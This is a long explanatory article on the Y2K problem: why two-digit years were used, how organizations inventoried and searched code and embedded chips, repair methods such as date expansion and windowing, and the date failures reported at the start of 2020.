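# Y2K Remediation as a Precedent for Coordinated Prevention of Systemic Technology Failure

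## The two-digit year and why it threatened many systems at once

The Y2K problem, or Millennium Bug, was the risk that software storing years as two digits would misread 2000 as 1900 or fail on the date. In the second half of the 1990s, governments and companies around the world searched their computer systems for the fault so they could repair it before the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. This work, called remediation, involved finding, repairing or replacing, and testing systems that mishandled dates. Fix on failure is the policy of repairing systems only after they fail, and a contingency plan is a prepared way to keep a service going if its systems fail.

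The rollover passed quietly, and people still dispute whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much of one to prevent, since the night would have been quiet in either case. Writers on AI have returned to the episode because they see a similar exposure. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, points to AI entering the same utilities, banks and telephone networks that worried officials in the 1990s. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, likens the software flaws that AI now finds in bulk to a Y2K in which nobody knows the date or which systems have the fault.

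### One subtraction

Suppose a personnel program calculates the age of someone born in 1965. It stores the birth year as 65 and the current year, 1999, as 99, so it computes 99 − 65 and correctly gets 34. A year later, the same instruction, which had worked for thirty years, computes 00 − 65 and gets −65 instead of 35.

The effect of a negative age depends on the code around the subtraction. One program may stop, which at least makes the fault obvious. Another may print −65 on a form, where a clerk will notice it. A program whose age field has no room for a minus sign is worse, because it records 65. A 35-year-old then appears to be of retirement age, and nothing in the record reveals the error. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) gives a similar example, in which the seven years from July 1998 to July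 2005 could come out as 93 because 05 − 98 is −93 and the minus sign is lost. The committee warned that bad data might go unnoticed until much later, when staff would have a backlog of errors to correct and no idea where they came from. Loeb stresses that it was next to impossible to predict which of these problems a given system would have.

Two-digit years could cause errors not only when programs subtracted dates but also when they sorted or compared them, which programs do constantly. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), a lecture by Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led the consultancy Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work, describes these problems. In the common year-month-day format, 31 December 1999 is 991231 and 1 January 2000 is 000101, so the later date sorts first, and a credit card that expires in 2000 appears to have expired about a century ago. Some personal computers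 reset their clocks to 1980 after the rollover, so new records on those machines could sort to the front of a file and be left out of all later processing.

Leap years posed a smaller risk. The year 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not, so software that read 00 as 1900 might reject 29 February 2000, though Thomas's teams never found a PC that made this error.

Two-digit years caused errors before 2000. Thomas recounts that in 1992 a school in Winona, in the United States, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds. Her birth year, 1888, was recorded as "88", and 92 − 88 is 4.

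### Why programmers left out the century

Storing years as two digits was a sensible decision at first. According to the Senate committee, memory for an IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, cost around $1 per byte, or one character. By 1999 a dollar bought about a million bytes. Much data was also entered on punch cards that held only 80 characters, so including "19" in every date wasted two columns each time. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) estimates that dropping the century saved about 1% of all data space. Even that small saving mattered, because in 1963 a megabyte of disk storage cost about $175 a month to lease. One economist, cited in a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books, argued that two digits would have been the rational choice in the 1950s even if everyone had foreseen the full repair bill, because the early savings compounded for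 so long.

Programmers also expected their work to be short-lived. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the repairs, had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s. He reportedly told Congress in 1998 that it "never entered our minds" that they would last more than a few years. In the testimony, as quoted by Thomas, Greenspan also said that he had been proud of the space he saved and that he would now struggle to follow his own code.

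People were still writing two-digit years in the 1990s, when memory was cheap and the century nearly over, partly out of habit but mainly because new systems had to work with old ones. *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* traces this pattern to competition between IBM and Honeywell in 1964. IBM had designed its new System/360 computers with enough capacity for four-digit years. Then Honeywell announced a cheap machine that could imitate an older IBM model, the 1401, including its memory-saving tricks. Fearing for its sales, IBM rushed out hardware that let the System/360 imitate the 1401 too. Customers then kept their old programs, which still used two-digit years.

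Programmers could have used four-digit years all along. Robert Bemer, an IBM programmer who worked on the business language COBOL, devised a feature that let programmers choose the length of a date field. According to Time's *The History And The Hype* (1999), he did it for a group of Mormons whose genealogical records spanned centuries. For years, hardly anyone else used it.

Official standards then codified the habit. A US federal standard of 1968 prescribed a six-digit date, and an American national standard of 1971 let users shorten the year. Loeb points out that both made some provision for four digits. *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, the revised proposal for the national standard, replaced a version that the drafters had withdrawn and added a form that included the century. So the drafters knew about the ambiguity, but they left the longer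 form optional, and most users chose the shorter one.

By then each organization had a good reason to keep using two-digit years. A new program could store four-digit years and still exchange two-digit dates with older programs, but the Senate Special Committee noted that the translation added complexity and cost. The benefit was decades away. Meanwhile, old equipment that organizations had expected to scrap stayed in use through repeated updates.

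### One convention, many programs, one date

Organizations live with software bugs because most affect one system at a time. A spare machine takes over, or staff switch to paper for the afternoon. This works only if failures are independent. If a payment system and its backup each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day, and the causes are unrelated, both fail on 1 day in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If a single shared fault causes every failure, both fail on 1 day in 100, and the backup provides no protection. When many systems fail at about the same time from a shared cause, it is called correlated failure. Thomas considered this the difference between Y2K and familiar software errors.

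The two-digit year was a convention, so it appeared in programs written independently, with no shared code, whereas an ordinary bug affects only the users of one product. Buying from a second supplier gave little protection, since that supplier had probably learned to write dates the same way. No single patch could fix the problem either, because the Senate committee counted over 500 programming languages in use. The convention was also in many embedded systems, which are chips with built-in software that control devices such as valves, lifts or medical instruments. These were easy to overlook, but their failure could have serious effects. Managers at Heathrow told Thomas that they would have to close the airport if its lifts failed.

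An organization that repaired all its own programs was still exposed to faults in other organizations' programs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which began work under United Nations auspices in 1999, warned in a passage Thomas quotes that bad data entering a newly repaired system could corrupt the whole company database. Physical dependence created a similar risk. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson noted in *The Millennium Bug* (1999) that European air traffic relied on more than two hundred systems besides air traffic control, including fuel pipelines, baggage handling and customs clearance. A failure in any of them could reduce the number of flights.

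A date fault shared by many computers can also disrupt one time zone after another as each reaches the same local time. Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* describes a small example from before 2000. At 3 p.m. on 1 November 1992, a clock fault in one line of Tandem computers disrupted cash machines and shop payment terminals in New Zealand. The fault recurred in successive time zones over the next four hours, until engineers found the error and reported a fix. The fix came before the fault reached Europe, and the disruption was also limited because it was a Sunday.

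A similar failure shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment on 31 December 1996. The plant's control software subtracted the number of days elapsed from 366. On the last day of a leap year the result was zero, which the program could not handle. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

Neither fault came from two-digit years, but both show how a shared date can make many systems fail at once. They also show how useful a few hours' warning is when the cause is a single known error. The 2000 rollover would also reach the world one time zone at a time, but engineers might face thousands of separate errors in those hours, each in a different program.

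### Failures that came early

Y2K failures could begin before January 1, 2000, because a program could fail as soon as it handled a date in 2000. A program that processed dates 180 days ahead, for example, could fail 180 days before the rollover.

Anderson saw an example of this in 1986, when he ran communications security at a British clearing bank. The bank was installing an American accounting package, and his manager noticed that it used two-digit years. Deposits with a term of 180 days would fail first, in early July 1999, followed by 90-day deposits in early October and even ordinary current accounts at the rollover. The manager warned his superiors that they would finish the installation in 1990 and could use the package for at most four years before they had to start removing it. They replied furiously that the board had approved the strategy and it could not be changed. He resigned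 in February 1987. The bank later spent a great deal of money on the repair, because it had customized the package so heavily that it could not install a corrected version without first removing most of its own changes.

Systems that handled dates further in the future met the problem earlier, some of them years before 2000. A thirty-year loan made in 1970 ended in 2000. Marks & Spencer is said to have rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In 1996 Visa told its member banks not to issue cards that expired after December 1999, and it lifted the restriction in late 1997, once it trusted its revised software. Colleges began enrolling the class of 2000 in about 1996. Airline reservation systems worked 330 days ahead, and New York State and Japan both began their 1999–2000 fiscal years in early 1999, without notable trouble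 according to The New York Review of Books. Some British card terminals looked only four working days ahead, and they began rejecting valid cards in the last week of December 1999.

Programmers had also often used 99 as a dummy value to mark the last record in a file, assuming 1999 was too far away to matter. Such software could go wrong during 1999 or before.

The Senate committee reported a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini in which 7% of 128 large US companies had experienced a Y2K problem by December 1997, and 37% by March 1998. The fivefold rise in three months probably reflects companies starting to look for problems as well as systems starting to fail, and Cap Gemini, which sold technology services, may have had an interest in high figures. Some increase would still be expected as more calculations involved dates after 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected failures to climb through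 1999, peak some time after the rollover and continue at a lower level for three to five years.

This spread helped because fewer failures would fall on a single night and managers could see some failures beforehand. But controllers and door locks that use only the current date would not fail early, so their risk stayed concentrated at midnight.

### From the first warnings to the rollover

Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for the four-digit year in 1960, according to a Time chronology. The concern took more than three decades to reach people who controlled budgets.

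- 1971: Bemer published *What's the Date?* in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*, advising "extreme caution" with two-digit years. Loeb treats it as the first published warning of the problem.
- 1979: Bemer repeated the warning in *Interface Age*, a magazine with a much wider readership, and now named the year 2000 as the point at which programs might fail.
- September 1993: Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published *Doomsday 2000* in the trade paper *Computerworld*. He predicted a bill in the billions of dollars and complained as much about his profession's reluctance to face the problem as about the dates. When he asked audiences who was working on it, one hand in ten counted as a good result.
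- May 1995: A British survey of 535 organizations found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, against 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organizations had done a full audit.
- 31 July 1996: Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton about what he called the "Year 2000 Time Bomb". He suggested, Slate recalls, that Clinton might want to put the military in charge. A House subcommittee had held the first congressional hearing a few months earlier.
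- July 1997: Senator Robert Bennett held the first Senate hearing on Y2K and financial services, after some bank regulators had shown little more than a general awareness of the issue.
- February to April 1998: Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with John Koskinen in the chair, and the Senate voted unanimously to set up its Special Committee.
- July 1998: Clinton told the National Academy of Sciences that, with proper action, Y2K would be "the first challenge of the twenty-first century successfully met".

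Most of the visible mobilization therefore happened in the last two years, but some private work had started far earlier. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its program by the end of 1996, after seven years and $30 million.

On the evening of 31 December 1999, Koskinen boarded a nearly empty flight to New York with a handful of reporters. Uenuma (2019) describes the trip as a deliberate show of confidence. The rollover caused scattered faults, including rejected credit cards and some brief shutdowns at nuclear reactors, but no general breakdown.

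## Finding date-dependent code and embedded chips

Organizations had to find their date-handling programs before they could repair them, and many did not know what software they owned. The Senate Special Committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs worldwide and warned that finding all their dates would be hard to automate. Embedded systems were even harder to check, because their owners often had no code to read and no list of the chips inside.

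### Taking inventory

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, covers most of the work. An agency doing a full inventory would go through these steps:

1. List the systems. Staff began with what the agency does, such as paying pensions, and listed every program, database and machine that the work depended on. They also had to include building controls and telephone exchanges, which IT departments often did not run.
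2. Find each system's owner and source code. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a compiler then translates into instructions for the machine. An agency could lose the text and go on running the translated program for decades. GAO told agencies to mark such programs as non-repairable, which left them to replace the program or do without it.
3. Search the source code for dates.
4. Map the interfaces, meaning every exchange of data with another system inside or outside the agency. Staff then had to notify the other side and plan for data that arrived corrupted or not at all.
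5. Rank the systems by how much harm a failure would do and how soon it would come, since programs that worked with future dates would fail first.

GAO expected that some agencies would lack the time or staff to fix everything, so it let them postpone work on marginal systems. Agencies applied this advice broadly. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) criticized them for working almost exclusively on about 7,300 "mission critical" systems, a small share of all federal systems, when many of the others also mattered. By then, however, organizations that had started late had little choice but to fix their most important systems first.

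A useful ranking required a good inventory, and many inventories were poor. Constance Morella's speech to the *National Institute of Standards and Technology International Symposium on the Year 2000* (1997) described a congressional survey in which the Department of Defense had not finished its inventory of code and the Department of Transportation had not responded. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest federal departments and agencies had finished assessing their systems, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

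The Army planned its repairs from an incomplete inventory. According to Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998), auditors found that the Army Materiel Command's cost estimate omitted 328 of the 505 systems it still had to repair. The Army also lacked basic facts about its 1,009 data exchange interfaces, such as how the data traveled. Without those facts, programmers could repair the systems at both ends of an exchange and still leave them unable to read each other's dates.

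Private companies had the same trouble. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, recounts testimony that many firms and public agencies had found that their inventories were inaccurate or did not exist. Some organizations documented their old systems for the first time, and those records would still be useful after the date problem had passed.

### Searching the code

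The obvious way to find dates in a program is to search for fields whose names suggest dates. In *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, Gothard and Rodner (1998) recommended building a list of name patterns such as `*-DATE` and `*-YY`, where the asterisk stands for any text, and tuning it on a sample of the organization's code. They considered building this list the most important step in the conversion.

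Searching code for date-related names flags many harmless fields. *A Year 2000 Tool Suite* (Bhattacharyya, 1998) describes a scanner that looks for words such as "age" and "date". It would also stop at "message" and "update", which contain those words, so it needs a list of words to ignore. Some names are ambiguous even to a person. *Validating Year 2000 Compliance* (van Deursen, Klint and Sellink, 1997) gives the example of a field called CURR, which could hold the current date in one program and a currency in another.

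The same searches also missed dates, because programmers had chosen obscure names, or names in Dutch or German, that no standard list contained. A tool could avoid most misses by flagging anything slightly suspicious, but then programmers would have to read all the harmless lines by hand. Field length helped a little, since a one-character field almost certainly had nothing to do with dates, while a 26-character time stamp might well contain one.

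Copying dates between fields is a more serious difficulty for name searches. Gothard and Rodner give the example of a COBOL program that moves a date from a field called WS-DATE to one called WS-HOLD1, and later from WS-HOLD1 to WS-HOLD2. A name search finds the first instruction, because it mentions WS-DATE, but misses the second, although WS-HOLD2 now holds a two-digit year that the program may use in a calculation.

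Data-flow analysis finds date fields by tracing where dates are copied. The tool starts from fields that certainly hold dates, such as one that receives today's date from the operating system. It marks every field that receives a copy, then every field that receives a copy from those, until it finds no more. It can then do the same across programs that pass data to each other.

This method finds WS-HOLD2, but it can also flag far too much. Suppose a program moves each line of a report into a general field, OUTPUT-LINE, before printing it. One of those lines is a date, so the tool marks OUTPUT-LINE as a date field. If the tool also treats anything moved into a date field as a date, it will now mark customers' names and telephone numbers as dates. Van Deursen and colleagues fixed this by no longer treating the relationship as symmetrical, since moving a date into a field does not show what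 else the program puts there. Van Deursen and Moonen (2001), in *An empirical study into COBOL type inferencing*, describe a related problem when tools group COBOL variables by how programs use them. They call it "pollution", because the groups grow to include variables that do not belong.

A third approach was to search the stored data for values that looked like dates. This did not work on empty files, and searching field descriptions did not work when nobody had written any. MC Press Online's *Chasing Names to Find Your Dates* therefore rated tools that used both methods as the best.

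No combination of methods could guarantee a complete search. Van Deursen and colleagues prove this with a program that runs another routine and then adds 1900 to a two-digit year. The addition needs repair only if the routine finishes, because otherwise the program never reaches it. But no method can determine for every program whether it will finish (the halting problem), so no tool can identify exactly the statements that need repair in every program.

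The proof covers all possible programs, and ordinary business code is much simpler. Van Deursen and colleagues thought a method might well cover 99% of the cases that occur in practice. At that rate, a company with 10,000 faulty statements would still miss 100 and have to catch them in testing.

### Billions of chips and few documents

The House committee reported that the world might have as many as 25 billion embedded microchips in use and that between 2% and 5% of them had the date problem, which implies an alarming 500 million to 1.25 billion faulty chips. The percentage came from testimony in March 1997 by Ann Coffou of the Giga Group, a consultancy. Even the total was uncertain, since Gartner put the number of embedded devices at 50 billion, according to the NZ Herald.

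Plant managers could not look up which of their chips were at risk. Manufacturers mass-produced chips without knowing what customers would use them for, and a single circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from several makers. Two devices with the same name, model number and year could contain different chips, so a successful test on one did not show that the other would work. The Senate committee concluded in early 1999 that nobody could tell which devices were faulty without checking each one.

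Embedded chips were also awkward to repair. Turley (1997), in *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled*, explains that the simplest controllers keep their program in memory that cannot be rewritten, often on a chip soldered to the board. An engineer who found a fault there might have to replace the whole board.

In June 1998, 18 months before the rollover, a witness for the gas utilities told the Senate committee that a typical utility had 50 to 100 systems with embedded processors, and that finding, replacing and testing them took 12 to 18 months. When the industry surveyed itself that summer, 60% of the companies that replied were still assessing their embedded systems or had not yet reached that stage. Fewer than one company in ten replied, and the committee suspected that these were the better prepared ones.

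Some early tests found serious faults. When Phillips Petroleum ran a Y2K test on a North Sea oil rig, a detector for hydrogen sulfide, a deadly gas, stopped working. When Chrysler turned the clocks forward at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system failed and people could not leave. These cases justified checking safety equipment, but they could not show how common such faults were, because tests that found nothing rarely made the news.

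### Why a clock was usually harmless

A chip can store a two-digit year that its device never uses. Turley gives the example of a lift that runs one program on weekdays and another at weekends. It needs the day and the time, but it has no reason to behave differently in 2000 than in 1999. The worst likely error was that a lift calculating the day of the week from the full date would read 2000 as 1900 and run its weekday program on Saturday, 1 January 2000.

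For a device to cause a serious Y2K problem, it needed a clock, and its program had to read the year, use it in a calculation or comparison that went wrong at 00, and let the result affect something that mattered. A device that only printed a wrong date on a log met every condition except the last.

The economist John Quiggin (2004) observes in *The Y2K scare* that many devices lose their date when someone changes the battery. If such a device depended on the right date, it would have failed at its first battery change, and its owner would have known about the problem for years. This argument is convincing for a door lock or a pump controller but weaker for large control systems, some of which get the time from an outside source. Some electricity grid control centers, for example, took it from navigation satellites, so they could depend on the correct date and still recover it after a power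 cut.

### From 2–3% to 0.001%

In late 1998 and early 1999, projections put the failure rate for embedded chips at 2–3%. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee's final report, analysis of test results predicted a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee did not name the tests.

At a failure rate of 2 to 3 percent, a plant with 10,000 chips would expect 200 to 300 failures. At 0.001 percent, it would expect 0.1, or on average one failure across ten such plants. A manager who expects 200 failures and doesn't know where they are has to check every chip, while one who expects 0.1 can check the safety equipment and leave most of the rest alone.

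The early figures included more than failures and covered too many chips. The House committee's figure was for chips that "have the date problem", which could include a chip that merely showed the wrong year. It also covered all microchips, most of which had no clock. Tech Monitor reported that Andy Kyte, an analyst at Gartner, gave separate rates for different kinds of device. More than 80% of all chips were simple microcontrollers, like those in washing machines, and he put their risk at 1 in 100,000, the same as the 0.001% figure from late 1999.

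| Estimate | What it covers | Rate | Expected number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, October 1998 | All microchips | 2–5% | 200–500 |
| Senate committee, late 1998 to early 1999 | Embedded chips | 2–3% | 200–300 |
| Senate committee, late 1999 | Embedded chips | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| Gartner | Simple microcontrollers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Gartner | Processors with a clock on the same board, temporary fault | 7% | 700 |
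| Gartner | Processors with a clock on the same board, lasting fault | 2% | 200 |
| Gartner | Processors that reach a clock over a network | Under 0.25% | Under 25 |

Gartner's 2% rate for lasting faults applied only to processors with their own clock. The early projections may have applied a similar rate to every chip, though the Senate committee does not explain the method behind them. Suppose that 100 of the plant's 10,000 chips are processors with their own clock and the rest are simple microcontrollers. At Gartner's rates, the plant would have about two lasting faults, most likely among those 100 processors, so an engineer should check those first.

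A rough calculation would also have cast doubt on the higher rate. If 2% of chips were faulty and the faults were randomly distributed, a board with 20 chips would have a 33% chance of containing at least one faulty chip (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a board with 50 chips would have a 64% chance. Engineers would then have found faults in a third or more of the boards they tested.

Auckland Healthcare had 14,000 items of biomedical equipment in its hospitals, and its engineers spent more than a year checking each type. Michael De Coursey, who managed the work, told the NZ Herald that they had found no item that threatened patients, despite earlier press reports about heart defibrillators. They did find equipment that mishandled the date, and they put luminous labels on it with instructions for staff, who usually only had to reset the date. De Coursey also had statements from the manufacturers. Ross Anderson's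 survey of Cambridge University's systems was similarly reassuring.

Most of the chips at North Shore City's waste treatment plant, also in New Zealand, did not use date functions. The project manager, John Gunn, replaced every chip that showed any hint of depending on the date, and said that one could never be sure whether the replaced chips would have caused trouble.

Replacements like these make the 0.001% figure hard to interpret. By the last quarter of 1999, engineers had already removed many of the most suspect chips, so the tests may have understated the original rate. The figure probably also left out minor date errors like those Auckland labeled. But even if the true rate was 100 times higher, the plant with 10,000 chips would have had 10 failures, far fewer than the 200 to 300 in the early projections.

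The lower figure also came too late to prevent much of the checking, although Turley had explained the main reason for it in December 1997: most embedded systems ignore the year. Kyte warned companies against getting stuck in endless inventories and wanted engineers, not IT staff, to assess the risks. He thought that in 95% of cases the best course was to switch the equipment off over midnight. Hospitals and sewage works had much equipment that they could not switch off, so they had to check it.

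## Repairing dates by windowing and the failures of 2020

Programmers could repair a two-digit year in several ways, but most of the cheap repairs would eventually stop working. *A Comparison of Year 2000 Solutions* (Fisher, 1998) lists three basic techniques, apart from retiring or replacing the system: expansion, encoding and windowing. *Y2K Solution Approaches*, from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists ten options, including a return to manual work.

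Date expansion stores the year in four digits. Windowing keeps two digits and uses a cut-off, the pivot year, to decide which century they belong to. The table compares these with the other main repairs.

| Repair | Programs | Stored data | Exchanges with other systems | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | Change wherever they use a date | Every year gains two digits | Partners accept four digits or convert | End of 9999 |
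| Fixed window | Apply a rule wherever they use a date | No change | Partners need the same pivot | At the first year past the window |
| Sliding window | Apply a rule that moves each year | No change | Partners need the same moving window | When a record outlives the window |
| Encoding the century | Change wherever they use a date | Every year changes form but not length | Partners decode or convert | Depends on the code; 2155 in one version |
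| 28-year shift | Convert dates on the way in and out | Every year falls by 28 | Add the 28 years back | End of 2027 |
| Replacement | New | Moves to the new system | Rebuilt | Depends on the new product |
| Turning back the clock | No change | New records carry a false year | Correct every date | When the false date reaches 2000 |

### Making room for the century

IBM's customer guide *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1998) describes expansion as the only complete, long-term repair and explains why it took so much work. Lengthening a date shifts every later field in the record. Suppose a payment record holds the date 981031 in columns 21 to 26 and the amount, 000500, in columns 27 to 32. After expansion, the date 19981031 fills columns 21 to 28 and the amount starts at column 29. A program that still reads the amount from columns 27 to 32 gets 310005 and treats a payment of 500 as one of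 310,005.

So an organization had to change every program that read the file, all at once, or write a bridge program to convert records between the old and new formats as they passed between programs. Bridges let staff convert programs one at a time. Files in the new format also took up more disk space, and the organization needed room for both versions during the conversion.

Some organizations did all this and had no trouble. Danny Allan, who worked on the repairs at Carleton University in Canada, told IT Brew that the team began eighteen months ahead. They searched the code of the mainframe that held grades and accounts and lengthened its date fields.

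Encoding avoided longer records by fitting the century into the existing space. A digit stored as an ordinary character takes one byte, but the packed decimal format fits two digits into a byte, so the two bytes that held 98 can hold 1998. Another version counted years from 1900 in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits instead of ten. The year 1999 became 63 and 2000 became 64. The highest two-digit hexadecimal number is FF, or 255, so the code would last until 2155.

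With packed dates, a program could tell from the first byte whether a date was in the old or the new form, so programmers could again convert programs one by one. With the hexadecimal code, every program that used the data had to change at the same time, and people reading a file to trace an error could no longer recognize the dates. IBM called this kind of encoding the least desirable repair.

### Moving the dates or the clock

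The 28-year shift moved the dates and left most calculations alone. An ordinary year moves each date forward by one day of the week and a leap year by two, so four years move it by five. Over 28 years the date moves forward by 35 days of the week, or five full weeks, so the calendar repeats. The pattern holds across the rollover because 2000 was a leap year.

ESJ's *Debunking Encapsulation* (1998), a trade-press commentary, gives the example of 31 October 1998 shifted back 28 years and stored as 701031. Both dates were Saturdays, so a payroll program that depends on weekdays still works. The years 1999 and 2000 become 71 and 72, which sort correctly. But 2027 becomes 99 and 2028 becomes 00, so the original problem returns. The commentary accused vendors of exploiting customers' fear that it was too late for anything better, and argued that the shift was no faster or less invasive than expansion.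 Every screen, report and outgoing file still needed a conversion, and anyone who opened the raw data saw dates from the wrong decade.

Turning back the clock required even less work. An operator set the machine's date to, say, 1972 and left the programs unchanged. This could work for a controller that keeps no history, but it worked badly for an accounts system, because a loan made in 1995 would appear to start 23 years in the future unless someone also shifted the stored dates. The Senate Special Committee reported that most repairs outside the United States were temporary rollbacks of this kind.

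Replacement could remove the problem altogether if the new software stored four-digit years, but many products did not. In January 2000, Ericson passed on a list of commercial packages and the windows they used (*So we don't live in a vacuum?*, 2000). Of these packages, 56% used windowing alone and another 10% combined it with expansion. Ericson had not verified the list, but it suggests that a company could pay for a whole new system and still get one that relied on a pivot year.

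### The windowing rule

People apply a window in their heads whenever they read 07/04/98 as a date in 1998, as *Date Compression and Year 2000 Challenges* points out. A program needs the rule spelled out. Let *yy* be the two-digit year and *p* the pivot year:

- If *yy* is less than *p*, the year is 2000 + *yy*.
- If *yy* is equal to or greater than *p*, the year is 1900 + *yy*.

With a pivot of 20, the program reads two-digit years below 20 as 20xx and all others as 19xx. Its window therefore runs from 1920 to 2019, and on 1 January 2020 it reads the year as 1920.

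Before 2020, the rule solves the subtraction problem, and someone born in 1965 is correctly 35 in 2000. A window always covers exactly 100 years, in this case 1920 to 2019, so someone born in 1915 would appear to have been born in 2015. Moving the pivot to 30 would add 2020 to 2029 but remove 1920 to 1929, so birth dates were a poor fit for windowing from the start.

Windowing left the stored dates unchanged, so the sorting problem remained. Programmers had to add code wherever a program sorted records or looked them up by date.

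A window could fail before its last year, as some programs had failed before 2000, because programs also process future dates. With a pivot of 20, a program would read the end date of a 25-year mortgage granted in 2000 as 1925.

A sliding window moves the pivot automatically each year. In IBM's example, a program accepts dates from 35 years before the current year to 64 years after it, so the window covered 1960 to 2059 in 1995 and 1961 to 2060 in 1996. IBM preferred this to a fixed window because nobody had to revise the program each year. But the program can misread old records. It reads a year stored as 60 as 1960 in 1995 and as 2060 in 1996. A sliding window can therefore run indefinitely only if the organization deletes or converts records before their dates fall out of the window.

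### When two systems use different pivots

Suppose an insurer uses a pivot of 50 and a bank uses a pivot of 20. The insurer sends the bank a policy's end year, 2025, as 25. Since 25 is greater than 20, the bank's program reads it as 1925 and treats the policy as long expired. Conversely, if the bank sends the insurer a customer's birth year, 1925, as 25, the insurer's program reads it as 2025 and treats the customer as not yet born.

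Each program follows its rule correctly, so testing either one alone would reveal no error. With these two pivots, the systems disagree by a century on 30 of the 100 possible two-digit years, those from 20 to 49.

IBM warned that all programs exchanging windowed dates had to make the same assumptions, but that each application would probably need its own window. Coordinating this is hard within one company and harder between companies. Microsoft's software used several rules on the same desktop. Newer versions of a shared Windows component used a sliding window, older versions assumed the current century, and Excel had its own rules, which varied by version.

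### Why windowing was so attractive

Mark Buchner, who ran a software company, wrote in *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (ESJ, 1999) that organizations had at first seen expansion as far superior. By May 1999 they were running out of time. The windowing routine could be as short as three lines, and the files did not have to change. The hard part was finding every place to insert it, which the searches described in the previous section could not guarantee.

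Buchner saw three choices after windowing: keep the window until the system was retired, expand the dates later, or replace the system. Gothard and Rodner likewise thought that a fixed pivot should come with a commitment to retire the application.

### What failed at the start of 2020

Reports of date failures came from several countries on 1 January 2020, and many people blamed old windowing repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* quotes the programmer Jef Poskanzer, who described a common repair that read the two-digit years 00–19 as the 2000s and 20–99 as the 1900s. Software using this pivot-20 rule would start reading 2020 as 1920 on that day. But Poskanzer began his description with "apparently", and the evidence for each case is weaker than the coverage suggested.

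The best documented fault was in Splunk, software that collects and searches the logs of other computers. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* traces the fault to a file of patterns for recognizing dates. The patterns required a two-digit year to begin with 9, 0 or 1, so the software accepted 90 to 99 and 00 to 19 but not 20. Unpatched copies would give new data the wrong time, which could spoil searches and cause the software to delete records too early or too late. Customers could correct the times only by patching the software and loading the data again.

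Splunk's two-digit cut-off at 2019 behaved much like a window, but it was not a leftover Y2K repair, since the company was founded in 2003. Programmers were still writing new cut-offs after the Millennium Bug had become widely known.

New York's parking meters got the most attention. About 14,000 of them stopped accepting cards but still took coins. According to NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020), dozens of American cities had the same problem, including Washington and Las Vegas. Crews in New York worked around the clock to reconfigure the meters one by one, and by 3 January they had finished just over 1,750.

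Flowbird, the meters' manufacturer, blamed a configuration error in an anti-fraud setting that disabled card payments. City officials, in CBS New York's *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*, said that the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020 and that the vendor had never updated it. An end date is different from a pivot year, because software with an end date stops when it was set to stop and does not mistake 2020 for 1920. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, also doubted that this was a Y2K fault, partly because the meters seemed to have failed on 2 January. The doubt is sound, but that reason for it is weak because Flowbird dated the failure to 1 January.

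In Poland, Novitus cash registers failed to move to 2020. Radio Kraków's *Gigantyczna awaria kas fiskalnych w całej Polsce* describes stoppages in shops, pharmacies and cinemas. At one pharmacy business, a technician had to collect the registers from each branch, take them to a service center and bring them back, while customers queued. New Scientist, as quoted in *The Pull of the Present* (2020), reported that thousands of registers were affected. The manufacturer mentioned only a clock error. A date window ending in 2019 would explain the failure, but so would several other faults.

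Oller (2020) reported in *2020 hit WWE 2K20 gamers with a crash-filled Y2K suplex* that the wrestling video game WWE 2K20 crashed for many players as the year changed. The game came out in 2019, so it cannot have been a repaired program from the 1990s. It might have contained older code that used windowing, but that is a guess.

| System | Documented cause | Evidence of a Y2K window |
|---|---|---|
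| Splunk | Pattern rejected two-digit years after 19 | A similar cut-off, but written after 2000 |
| Parking meters | Anti-fraud setting with an end date | None |
| Polish cash registers | Clock error | Presumed from the date |
| WWE 2K20 | Not established | Presumed from the date |

None of the four best-known failures of 2020 has been traced to a window from a Y2K repair. Such windows probably did cause some failures that year, perhaps in less visible systems. A stopgap Y2K fix to Peter Neumann's own mail system had already failed on 1 January 2001, according to his records of computer failures, which SRI International hosts.

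### The 80% estimate

According to a New Scientist passage quoted by O’Gara (2020), an "estimated 80 per cent of computers fixed in 1999" used windowing. Much of the 2020 coverage included this figure. The quoted passage gives neither the source of the estimate nor the method used to make it.

The 80% estimate covers only computers fixed in 1999, the final year, when there was little time for any other method. It would exclude organizations that finished early, such as the New York Stock Exchange, so the share among all repairs could be much lower.

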